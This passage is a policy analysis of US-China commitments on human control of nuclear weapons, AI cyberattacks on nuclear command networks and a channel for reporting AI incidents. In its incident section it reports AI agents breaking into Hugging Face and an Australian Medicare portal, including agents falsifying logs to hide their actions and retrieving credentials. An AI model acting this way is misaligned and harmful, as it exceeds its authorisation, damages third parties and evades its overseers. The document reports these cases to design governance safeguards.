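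The most important word in the table is "informing". A president learns of an attack through early warning and hears the possible responses from advisers, so a promise to keep a human involved in informing the decision should cover both early warning and advice. Congress left the word out of its law, which covers only what happens after the president has decided. The law also describes a policy that AI "should not compromise", which is weaker than a prohibition. The American promise on warning and advice therefore depends on the executive branch, and a later president could drop it without asking Congress.

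The Pentagon's definitions may also be changing. In June 2026, Trump ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping the systems controllable, and gave it 90 days to update its directive on autonomy in weapons, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026).

China's wording is looser. China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that China's defence ministry repeated in March 2026 that humans must control "all relevant weapon systems", but the ministry did not explain which systems are relevant. The white paper also said China was improving its strategic early warning and its command and control, according to the Arms Control Association. Chinese practice may be stricter than the wording suggests. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* reports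 that only Xi, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, has the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and argues that authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to hand such decisions to anyone or anything else.

### China and the Seoul text

In September 2024, two months before Lima, a summit in Seoul on military AI adopted a non-binding "Blueprint for Action". Sixty of the 100 countries present endorsed it, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). China attended but did not endorse it.

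Xi's agreement in Lima makes it unlikely that Beijing wanted to keep the option of a machine launching its missiles, as Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) suggested. The Chinese embassy in Seoul did not immediately respond to a request for comment on China's refusal to sign, and no official Chinese explanation has emerged, so any account of China's reasons is an inference. Experts had told GZERO Media that Beijing had signalled support at the United Nations for human control of powerful weapons but avoided direct statements on nuclear decisions.

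One plausible reason is scope. The Seoul sentence covered "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, while the Lima sentence covered only the decision. A country building up its early-warning systems might well accept the Lima sentence and refuse the Seoul one. China may also have objected because the summit had copied the Seoul sentence almost word for word from the American, British and French paper of 2022. Or Beijing may have preferred to make such a promise to the American president and get something in return. The difference in scope fits the texts best, but the other reasons remain possible.

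Washington has not been consistent either. A 2023 draft of the US declaration on responsible military AI included nearly the same sentence, but the current version does not (Kimball 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). American negotiators who asked China to accept the Seoul wording would have to explain why the United States had removed it from its own declaration. They would do better to start from the Lima sentence and propose additions one at a time, which would also show them where Beijing objects.

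### Ways to write the commitment

The simplest addition is an explicit ban on machines deciding to launch. Both governments already favour it, and it would not need revising every time the technology changes. It would also rule out some seriously proposed systems, such as automatic retaliation. But a leader could comply and still approve whatever the software recommends. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024), published within three weeks of Lima, Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan already asked what should come next. The ban would also leave out non-nuclear weapons that use AI to find and destroy nuclear missiles, which Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, treat separately from the risks inside NC3.

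Drafters could instead set limits for each function. Kimball would keep early-warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch authority, so that no fault in them could cause a launch. He would also forbid using AI to select targets for nuclear war plans or to choose new ones once a nuclear war had begun. The other limits in the table are illustrations.

| Function | Possible limit | Main difficulty |
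|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and supply | None | Small errors could go unnoticed |
| Defending one's own networks | AI may act alone, but only inside those networks | An automatic response could spill over |
| Early warning | AI may raise an alarm but has no connection to launch systems | People may still accept the alarm without checking |
| Advice | Human staff prepare their own options first | Staff may use AI to prepare them |
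| Targeting | No AI selection of nuclear targets | Planners already rely on computers |
| Sending orders | AI may route an order but never create one | A fault could block a real order |

This approach has the advantage of distinguishing helpful uses of AI from dangerous ones. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), for example, identifies opportunities in planning and predictive maintenance, as long as people continue to exercise judgement in critical decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* similarly separates stabilising uses from destabilising ones.

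But a complete list would be very hard to negotiate. By some estimates, American NC3 consists of more than 200 separate systems (Institute for Security and Technology, *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems*, 2025), and neither country will want to describe its own systems. Even the single sentence agreed in Lima took "a year of grinding diplomacy", according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026).

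There is also a real case against limiting advice. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that a president with only minutes to respond cannot consider the options carefully, and that AI might let him compare the military effects and civilian deaths of several responses. The advice might be worse than what a large staff could produce in days, but he would not have that much time. This argument is strongest for software that calculates the consequences of an option someone has already proposed, and weaker for software that selects which options to propose, because a president in a hurry is unlikely to ask what was left out.

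Requiring a person to confirm each warning independently would address the most obvious danger without a full list of systems. An officer would have to check the alarm against a source that did not pass through the same software before anyone told a leader that an attack was confirmed. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, warned that merged data "may create false confidence" in what leaders think they know (Shanahan 2025, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, quoted by Kimball).

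Whether an officer can check an alarm against an independent source matters more than whether an officer is present. Suppose, using invented figures, that a warning system raises one false alarm every 1,000 days. An officer with direct access to radar data might catch 99% of these, so one would reach the leader about every 270 years. An officer who sees only the software's summary might catch 10%, so one would reach the leader about every three years, even though a human had confirmed it. Both arrangements would satisfy a clause that required only "human confirmation".

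The main objection is that a second check takes time. It may have to wait until radar can detect the missile, and a country that plans to fire before the missiles land has few minutes to spare. China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* reports that China's move towards such a posture gives it more reason to use AI to process warning data. Beijing might therefore resist this rule more than a ban on AI making launch decisions. Washington might too, since it also keeps the option of launching under attack.

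Governments would find it easier to accept duties to test software and train people, because they can describe how they test without revealing the results. Training could include exercises in which the software gives a wrong answer with high confidence, so that officers practise overruling it. But these duties would not prohibit anything, and a government could run a test and ignore the result.

A sensible first text would combine the ban on launch decisions with independent confirmation. Each government could publish its own limits on particular functions, as encouraged by a December 2025 UN General Assembly resolution that, according to Kimball, urges nuclear powers to publish policies keeping any NC3 containing AI under "human control and oversight". Publishing separately would avoid a joint list of secret systems, and either government could still question the other's published limits.

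### A red line around nuclear networks

Keeping a person in charge of launching missiles does not protect the networks that person relies on. In September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed rules for AI cyberattacks on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Brookings published their proposals together in *Advancing human control of military AI*, and The Straits Times carried a Reuters article about them, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

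Sisson would give humans sole authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. She worries that an AI system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the country under attack might not be able to tell whether the other had ordered it.

Jiang would forbid AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He would also protect critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and healthcare. He wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise the two countries could use the same words to justify different levels of machine autonomy.

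Both proposals would still let a person order a cyberattack on NC3, which makes them easier for the two militaries to accept. The United States has studied ways to stop a missile before it takes off, known as "left of launch". The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the public use of the term to a 2014 memo by the heads of the US Army and Navy, which mentions "non-kinetic" means of defence, a category that includes cyberattacks. The Pentagon would probably resist a total ban on such attacks, but it could accept a rule that required a person to order them.

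The same feature limits what the rule can achieve. A cyberattack that blinds a country's warning radars is just as frightening if a general ordered it. The victim would also struggle to find out whether the rule had been broken, because only the attacker knows who or what gave the order. *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (Townhall, 2026), by a retired American nuclear officer, supports a ban on AI-directed strikes on nuclear command and warning systems. It also calls unverifiable arms control "theater" and argues that treaties should focus on observable behaviour. By that standard the ban has a problem, because outsiders cannot observe what part AI played in an attack.

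The rule could still be useful inside each military, because it would define which targets commanders may never leave to an AI agent. Commanders have their own reason to follow it, since they don't want software to attack a nuclear power's warning system without permission.

Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, and even deciding who should discuss them would be hard. According to The Straits Times, China's Foreign Ministry handles AI in its arms control department, alongside nuclear weapons and missiles, while Washington divides the subject among the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua has also argued for red lines that both countries recognise (Xiao, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*), so the idea has some support among Chinese experts beyond Jiang.

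### Where a nuclear network begins

A rule about NC3 needs a way to tell which systems are part of it, but many satellites, cables and command posts serve both nuclear and conventional forces, which specialists call entanglement. American infrared satellites, for example, watch for nuclear missile launches but can also detect conventional ones. In a war over Taiwan, China might want to blind these satellites to stop American defences from intercepting its conventional missiles. Washington would then lose part of its nuclear warning and might think a nuclear attack was coming.

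Kimball warns that the Pentagon's plan to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems will make this problem worse. If the two were connected, an attack on a conventional network could look like an attack on the arsenal. The plan also creates a dilemma for American negotiators. The more systems the Pentagon connects to NC3, the more Washington could declare off limits, but if it declared them all off limits, Beijing would reasonably suspect that it meant to protect America's conventional forces.

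Satellite internet makes the boundary even harder to draw. Jiang (2026) wrote in a May policy brief that services such as Starlink have blurred the line between space and cyberspace, and that cyberattacks on satellites or ground stations could compromise nuclear command. Companies own some of this equipment and use it to serve many customers, so an attacker may not know who depends on it.

Experts from both countries have studied the problem before. The report *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability*, by Levite and American and Chinese colleagues, included contributors from Shanghai research institutes and a former fellow of the Chinese military's National Defense University. Jiang recalls that participants in the unofficial dialogue called for attention to entanglement, but that the two governments never took up their points. His own proposals come from a similar process, so the governments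 may not take them up either.

Drafters could use a narrow definition that covers only systems serving nuclear forces alone. That would be clear, but it would leave out the warning satellites, whose loss might cause the most alarm. They could instead name functions, such as detecting missile launches or sending launch orders, and protect any equipment that performs them. This would cover more of the danger but lead to some argument over shared equipment. For a rule that merely requires a person to approve an attack, the broader definition seems better, because asking for approval does little harm when a commander is unsure whether a satellite has a nuclear role.

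### Why spying looks like an attack

An intruder who wants to spy on a network or disable it first has to find a weakness, get in, map the system and stay hidden. The two operations differ only at the end, when someone decides whether to copy data or do damage. A defender who discovers the intrusion before then sees the same traces either way.

The defender's guess about an intruder's purpose therefore depends on the political situation. Suppose that in quiet times 99 of every 100 intrusions into warning networks are only for spying, but that in a crisis half are preparations for an attack. A defender who finds an intruder can then reasonably stay calm in quiet times but has good reason to be alarmed in a crisis, even though nothing on the network has changed. An American spy who entered a Chinese warning network years earlier to learn about false alarms could cause panic if discovered during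 a crisis.

According to China Brief, Chinese experts think AI-enabled cyberattacks could disrupt nuclear infrastructure and increase the pressure to use nuclear weapons in a crisis.

A ban on spying is unrealistic, since each country wants to know about the other's nuclear forces and such knowledge can sometimes reassure it. The red line could instead cover unauthorised entry by an AI system as well as damage, so that agencies could still spy on NC3 if a person approved each operation. If the line covered only damage, an AI agent could break into a warning network, install the means to disable it and still be within the rules.

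AI is making intrusions of all kinds easier. In an earlier talk, *AI's Implications for Nuclear Weapons Systems*, the Institute for Security and Technology judged that defenders had the advantage outside areas such as phishing, but probably not for long. Since then, Anthropic's Mythos has alarmed both governments, and AI agents have broken into Hugging Face. UK AISI estimated that open models are a few months behind closed ones. If that is also true for hacking, groups outside government will get similar tools soon after the leading companies do.

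None of this shows that an AI agent could break into NC3. Militaries isolate much of it from the internet, and some of its equipment is old and unusual. But an agent could cause alarm without reaching a launch system, for example by entering a ground station that passes on warning data. A third party not bound by a US-China rule could be running the agent, and each country might suspect the other of having broken the rule.

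### Testing a draft clause

Difficult cases show more about a commitment than its general wording does. The following draft combines the ban on launch decisions, independent confirmation and the red line around NC3:

> Only a person authorised by national law may decide to use nuclear weapons, and that person must decide on each use when it arises. No one may present a nuclear attack warning to that person as confirmed until an officer has checked it against a source that does not depend on the same software. No AI system may enter or disrupt the other country's nuclear command, control and communications unless a person has ordered the operation.

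The draft allows a filter that discards sensor readings it classifies as false, because the second sentence applies only to warnings that reach a leader. That is mostly desirable, since a good filter removes false alarms. But the filter could also discard signs of a real attack, and no officer would know there was anything to check. Adding a duty to keep the discarded readings and let officers see them would help. The two countries could still set their filters differently, because a country that plans to fire before missiles land cannot risk missing a warning the way a country that trusts its second strike can.

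The draft's biggest gap is that it also allows a chatbot to rank the president's options, since the president still chooses. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that menus produced by algorithms may neglect creative responses. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) counts China's DeepSeek among the language models that lean towards nuclear options in simulated crises. Drafters could ban such rankings, but staff under pressure might use them anyway without saying so. It may be more practical to require that human advisers first present at least one option without nuclear weapons, including the option to wait. Both militaries could rehearse this.

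It is harder to judge whether a launch order given in advance counts as human control. In the 1950s, President Eisenhower authorised some American commanders to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him, so a person would still have made the final decision. Leaders who fear a cyberattack on their communications may be tempted to do the same. In war games described in Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, some players facing that threat let officers at missile sites decide for themselves whether to launch.

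The draft permits advance orders that let an officer launch nuclear weapons if national law gives the officer authority and the officer really decides. It does not permit an order such as "fire if the warning screen shows an attack", because the officer would then have nothing to decide and the software would in effect start the war. The two kinds of order can look alike on paper. Drafters might add that an officer must be free to refuse, though few militaries would welcome this. If the aim is to keep AI out of the decision, they could instead forbid only advance orders that an AI system's output would trigger.

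Some players in the same war games went further and wanted to automate their launches completely. The Soviet Union built something close to this in the 1980s, a system often called Dead Hand that was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the Soviet leaders. According to most accounts, leaders would have switched it on in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, it would have passed launch authority to a small crew in a bunker.

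The draft bans a fully automatic version. A version with a crew might be allowed if the crew could refuse to fire and had its own way to check for an attack. The ban would matter because automatic systems have supporters. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) mentions two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who want the United States to build one.

Automation could also make nuclear threats more effective. Schwartz and Horowitz presented members of the British parliament and the public with a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens nuclear strikes if NATO intervenes. Participants found the threat more credible, and were more likely to back down, when an automated system would carry it out. A government aware of this effect might want such a system for blackmail as well as for defence. A US-China ban would not bind Russia, which is a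 reason to raise the subject in the three-way talks that the presidents promised in Shenzhen.

In the last case, an American officer orders an AI agent to copy data from a Chinese military supply network. The agent finds a connection to a missile-warning network and follows it. The draft fails here because the officer ordered an operation and could claim that the clause allowed it. The draft's third sentence should require a person to approve entry into the specific network.

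Even then, the officer may not know which Chinese networks carry warning data, and China will not publish a map of them, because it would also guide an attacker. The rule would therefore have to list permitted networks instead of forbidden ones, so that the officer could restrict the agent to the supply network without knowing what lies beyond it. The restriction would have to be technical, such as blocked connections, since agents do not reliably obey instructions. The same rule should restrict defensive software to its own country's networks, so that it could not follow an intruder into the other country's. Jiang fears that one country's AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack.

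### When a shared glossary hides the disagreement

Jiang's shared definition would make a clause like this easier to apply, but shared wording can also hide differences in what countries do. China led work on a joint glossary of nuclear terms, which the five nuclear powers published in 2015. It gave diplomats and translators agreed terms in several languages, which is useful when a mistranslation could cause offence or alarm. But it did not require any country to describe how its own forces work, and it did not stop Washington and Beijing from using "strategic stability" loosely at their summit in May 2026.

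"Human control" could fail in the same way. Suppose both governments define it as a decision by an authorised person who has adequate information and time. In one country, the leader receives reports from two separate sensor networks and has ten minutes to question them. In the other, the leader sees a single verdict from AI software and has 90 seconds to confirm it. Both governments could truthfully claim to meet the definition, because each decides for itself what is adequate. The glossary would then do some harm, because either government could cite it as proof that they had agreed.

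A longer definition would help only a little. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia has opposed putting "meaningful human control" and similar phrases into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. Any three-way text with Russia would have to overcome that objection. Pakistan supports the phrase and has urged every nuclear power to endorse it.

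American and Chinese experts in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue have taken a more promising approach to AI terms. The two teams wrote parallel glossaries so that each could see precisely what the other meant (Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*). Placing two definitions side by side shows differences that a single compromise definition can hide.

The governments could do the same with cases. Each would separately write down whether it considers the filter, the chatbot, the advance order, the retaliation system and the straying agent consistent with human control, and then they would exchange answers. The cases are hypothetical, so neither would have to reveal what it has built. If Beijing accepted a retaliation system with a crew and Washington did not, the negotiators would know which sentence to work on next.

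## Building a channel for reporting AI incidents

If an American AI agent strayed into a Chinese missile-warning network, Washington would have to tell Beijing quickly that nobody had ordered it, and Beijing would need some reason to believe this. The incident channel that the two governments promised in September 2026 could carry that message, but they have not published its design. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, wondered whether "incident" covers a stolen model or a market crash, and asked "who sits at each end".

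A complete channel has six parts. Companies report incidents to their own government. The government compares each report with an agreed threshold and, if the incident is serious enough, sends the other government a notice in a set format. Both governments have to keep trained staff on call, give them a quick route to their leaders, and test the channel regularly.

### Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents

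Agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, according to VOA. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report of August 2026. It admitted the breach the same month, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

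In the other case, an internal OpenAI agent was doing ordinary research on medical spending. On 18 June, American time, it failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November.

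OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, and TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August. On 10 September the company emailed a public address for cybersecurity tips. Staff checked that inbox once a day and it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. They found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived.

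| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI knew | 20 July | 11 or 12 August |
| Affected party learned who was responsible | By the end of July | 11 September |
| Prime minister's office learned | Does not apply | 19 September |
| Public learned of the break-in | 16 July | 24 September |

The email came 84 days after the Medicare break-in. OpenAI noticed nothing for about the first 55 days, and told ITPro it spent the other 29 "validating and investigating the facts".

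The email was still inaccurate after that month of checking. In it, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, such as passwords. OpenAI later said the agent had retrieved some, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that OpenAI had learned it is "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026)).

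The company took a month to tell the government of Australia, an American ally, about a minor break-in at a portal that held no patient records. It might wait longer to tell China about a break-in at one of its military networks.

### What the Cold War channels did

In the Cuban missile crisis, some messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The hotline that followed in 1963 carried text by teleprinter, which gave each side time to read and translate a message before replying. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate. An AI channel would similarly have to explain an alarming event before the other government draws its own conclusion.

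Washington used the hotline again in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war (War on the Rocks, 2026). But a hotline cannot settle a real conflict of interests. When Moscow hinted that it might send troops to Egypt, the United States still put its forces on a higher nuclear alert.

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, often called the accidents agreement. Each had to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation and risk starting a war. Each also had to report signs of interference with its missile-warning systems if the interference could create such a risk. This second duty suits AI incidents well because it falls on the country that detects the interference. As the Hugging Face case shows, the victim may know about an attack days before the developer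 does.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement covered more frequent dangers, such as warships and aircraft that harassed or nearly hit each other. It set rules for signals and manoeuvres and banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships. Officers from the two navies met every year to review the incidents, so people who understood ships handled the complaints. AI specialists could review minor break-ins in the same way, without involving the presidents.

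In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in the State Department and the Soviet defence ministry. Staff there exchanged routine notices, such as warnings of missile tests, which gave them practice using the link when nothing was wrong. The governments extended the centres' work to cyber incidents in 2013. According to War on the Rocks, President Obama used the hotline on 31 October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. A channel designed for accidents can therefore also carry accusations, and its users need to be able to tell the two apart.

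### Why Beijing has left calls unanswered

The United States and China agreed on a secure link between their presidents in 1998 and another between their defence ministries in 2008, and they added a cybercrime hotline in 2016 (Freeman and McFarland, *Seatbelts for Speeders*, 2026).

In April 2001 an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island. China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the American ambassador. The two countries had no defence line then, but they had one by February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory. American officials had thought the line was meant for cases like this, but when Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his counterpart on it, Beijing refused. China's defence ministry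 said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere".

Freeman and McFarland offer two main explanations, the first of which is political. Chinese leaders see crisis lines as "seatbelts for speeders", which make American forces feel safer about operating near China. Chinese strategists also write about crises as opportunities to show resolve and gain leverage, and answering the phone promptly could reduce those opportunities.

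The second explanation is bureaucratic. Information in the Chinese system mostly flows downwards, and a junior official who talks to a foreign government risks accusations of foreign influence. Nobody wants to answer until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which can take days. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, a manual based on more than 15 years of crisis simulations and dialogues with Chinese participants, adds that lower-level officials tend to delay bad news for fear of punishment. It also faults Washington, where leaders may misread a slow reply.

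Better procedures could help with the bureaucratic problem but not much with the political one. But an AI accident may be an easier case than the balloon. In autumn 2020 Beijing feared that Donald Trump would start a military crisis before the election. General Mark Milley, the top American officer, reassured his Chinese counterpart over the defence line, and unofficial dialogues had helped by passing Chinese concerns to the Pentagon. China had an obvious interest in hearing that no attack was coming, and it would have the same interest if an American AI agent accidentally entered one of its networks. If the agent were Chinese, Beijing would have to make the call and admit a fault, which seems much less likely judging by this record.

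The US and Chinese militaries could discuss a channel for reporting AI incidents in their existing Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group, which met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon official responsible for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei led the Chinese side. They agreed that practical communication measures are important and discussed additional channels, according to the Pentagon account in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026).

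The Pentagon describes the group's meeting as annual, and a Chinese defence ministry statement carried in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026) counts this one as the fourth. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* called it the group's first. Neither government's statement mentions AI or says that the memorandum promised in September is ready.

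### Getting the news from the company to the government

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in October that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. OpenAI published a voluntary framework on 16 September. Tom's Hardware reports that cases affecting someone else go on a "Slow Track", although OpenAI says it intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible.

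Voluntary reporting is quick to set up, and companies may be more open if they do not fear punishment. But a company that has broken into a foreign network has strong reasons to wait before reporting it, including possible prosecution. Australia, for example, is examining whether the Medicare break-in was a crime. A legal duty to report would remove that choice, and Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. The law could also prevent a prompt report from being used against the company that files it. Without that protection, company lawyers will want to review the full report before it is sent.

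The reporting deadline should run from the first reasonable suspicion. A 24-hour deadline of this kind would have removed almost all of the 29 days OpenAI spent checking. It would not have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI noticed, because only better monitoring of its agents could have done that. A law could require companies to monitor running agents that have internet access and to keep records the agents cannot alter.

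China requires network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours, under rules in force since November 2025. These rules mainly cover operators whose own networks suffer an incident, so developers may need a separate duty to report when their AI agents break into someone else's network. Neither kind of rule helps much when an unknown person runs a downloaded open-weight model, since the victim's report may then be the only one.

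### Deciding what to tell the other government

The experts VOA interviewed suggested different thresholds for reporting an incident. Triolo thought an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She said news of an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders.

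The 2026 cases show how much the choice matters. The last column below imagines that the Medicare portal had belonged to the Chinese government.

| Possible threshold | Hugging Face | Medicare portal, if Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a system in the other country | No, both companies were American | Yes |
| Serious physical or economic harm | Probably not | No |
| Harm to nuclear command or similar systems | No | No |
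| Many agents acting outside their developer's control | Yes | No |

Triolo's wording could cover an American agent breaking into an American company, since he spoke of resources in "either country". The table uses a narrower version because neither government is likely to report every domestic break-in to its rival. Even so, people in both countries download models from Hugging Face. If the agents had tampered with those files, Chinese users would have had good reason to want a warning.

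A low reporting threshold gives staff practice and catches small problems early, but it would also produce many notices. OpenAI alone published six reports of misbehaving models with its September framework, and it is reviewing tests back to November 2025 for more. A high threshold protects secrets and leaders' time, but a developer often cannot tell at first whether an incident is serious. For example, an AI agent in an unknown Chinese network could be reading statistics or missile-warning data.

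Two levels of notice would work better than one. A routine notice would be due within, say, three days of confirming that an AI agent had broken into a government or essential service in the other country. An urgent notice would be due within minutes if the agent might have reached a military network, was disrupting an essential service or could not be stopped. A Chinese equivalent of the Medicare case would have required a routine notice in August. The Hugging Face attack would have required an urgent notice only if it had reached Chinese systems.

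### What a notice should say

A notice should state what happened, whether anyone authorised it, what the sender is doing about it and what the sender does not know. For the missile-warning case it might read:

> An AI agent run by a company in our country entered a network in yours at 14:00 Beijing time, at the addresses listed below. We have found no sign that our government ordered this and are still checking. The company stopped the agent at 14:20. We do not know what it copied or changed, or whether other agents are active. We will write again at 15:00.

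The second sentence is the hardest. The Straits Times reports that Jiang, who also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, wants governments to be able to describe an operation as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last option is essential for speed, because the official on duty will not know every secret operation of every intelligence agency, and finding out could take hours.

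A government that had ordered the intrusion could write the same notice, so the notice should include something the recipient can check. Chinese defenders could look at the listed addresses to see whether the intruder stopped at 14:20. If it did, that would show that the sender knew which agent was responsible and could stop it, though it would not prove that the intrusion was accidental.

Written notices also suit the Chinese system better than calls. Freeman and McFarland cite a proposal by Christian Ruhl, an expert on global risks, for a text line that lets the recipient acknowledge a message without sending a formal reply. A junior officer could then confirm receipt without committing the government to anything.

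### Staff on call and a route to the leaders

Triolo told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. Institute staff understand models and look less threatening than a general, but they may not know which networks matter to the military. A defence ministry knows this, though it shares little and may regard every intrusion as hostile. A joint international centre would conflict with the position of Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, who says dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

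The simplest arrangement would be a technical desk in each capital for routine notices and a military desk for urgent ones. Each urgent notice would go to both desks. Bessent and He could supervise the technical desks but should not have to receive notices themselves at all hours. Each desk also needs a way to confirm that a message is genuine, which a public inbox open to hoaxes does not provide.

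According to the Australian documents, Services Australia, which runs the portal, confirmed the weakness five days after the email and rated the incident "low" in impact. It told the country's digital intelligence agency that evening. The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute heard about it four days later. Reporting one level at a time was defensible for an incident involving health statistics, though politically embarrassing.

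A notice about missile warning can't travel that way, but it could go to the leader's office and the specialists at the same time, labeled as unconfirmed. Leaders may then get frightening false alarms and start to ignore them. Reserving this route for nuclear command and a few other systems would keep false alarms rare. Notifying the leader's office directly would also bypass officials who prefer to hold back bad news, which the Quincy Institute identifies as a problem on the Chinese side.

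### Testing the line

American and Soviet operators tested the 1963 hotline every hour by exchanging neutral texts, such as passages from literature, which confirmed that the equipment worked and that someone was monitoring it. The US-China defence line presumably also worked in February 2023, but officials in Beijing were unwilling to take the call.

Tests of an AI channel should include people with the authority to approve a reply. One desk could send an exercise notice at an unannounced hour, and both governments could record how long the acknowledgement and the approved answer each took. If the acknowledgement took two minutes and the answer nine hours, they would know to look for delays in the approval process. Announced exercises are easier to accept, because neither military has to worry that a drill is cover for something else, but they measure only how a prepared team performs.

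Experts told VOA that even an initial exchange of information about recent incidents would be a success for the dialogue. The Medicare case would suit a first exercise because the facts are public and no Chinese system was involved. American officials could write the notice they would have sent if the portal had been Chinese, and Chinese officials could say how they would have responded. The two sides could then swap roles, using a Chinese incident.

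### An intrusion, minute by minute

In the following timeline, an American company's AI agent enters a Chinese ground station that relays missile-warning data. The two countries are in a tense week over an unrelated issue and have no channel for reporting AI incidents. The times are illustrative.

| Minute | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent leaves its test environment | The agent enters the ground station's network |
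| 10 | Nobody has noticed | Security software flags an intruder |
| 20 | Engineers see odd traffic and stop the agent | Officers disconnect the station, and some warning data stops arriving |
| 35 | Engineers trace the addresses to China but not to missile warning | Headquarters hears that an intruder has hit missile warning |
| 55 | The company's lawyers agree to call the government | Staff prepare a briefing, and mobile missiles begin to disperse |
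| 75 | Officials ask intelligence agencies whether any of them ordered it | The leader hears the briefing |
| 90 | Washington sends a message | A duty officer receives it but may not reply |
| 120 | Satellites show Chinese missiles on the move | The leader approves an answer |

The agent stopped at minute 20, before headquarters in Beijing had heard of it. Washington then took 70 minutes to tell Beijing that it had stopped. The engineers took 15 minutes, the lawyers 20 and the government 35. In Beijing, 65 minutes passed between the first alert and the leader's briefing, where officials could only describe the intrusion as an attack. After the American message arrived, Beijing's officials needed another half-hour to get permission to answer, and by then Washington had its own reason for alarm.

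With a working channel, the company would call a government desk at minute 25, as soon as it had stopped the agent. The desk would send an urgent notice at minute 30, saying it was still checking whether anyone had authorised the operation. A Chinese officer would acknowledge it a minute later. Headquarters would then have the notice before its own first report arrived at minute 35, and the leader would hear both together.

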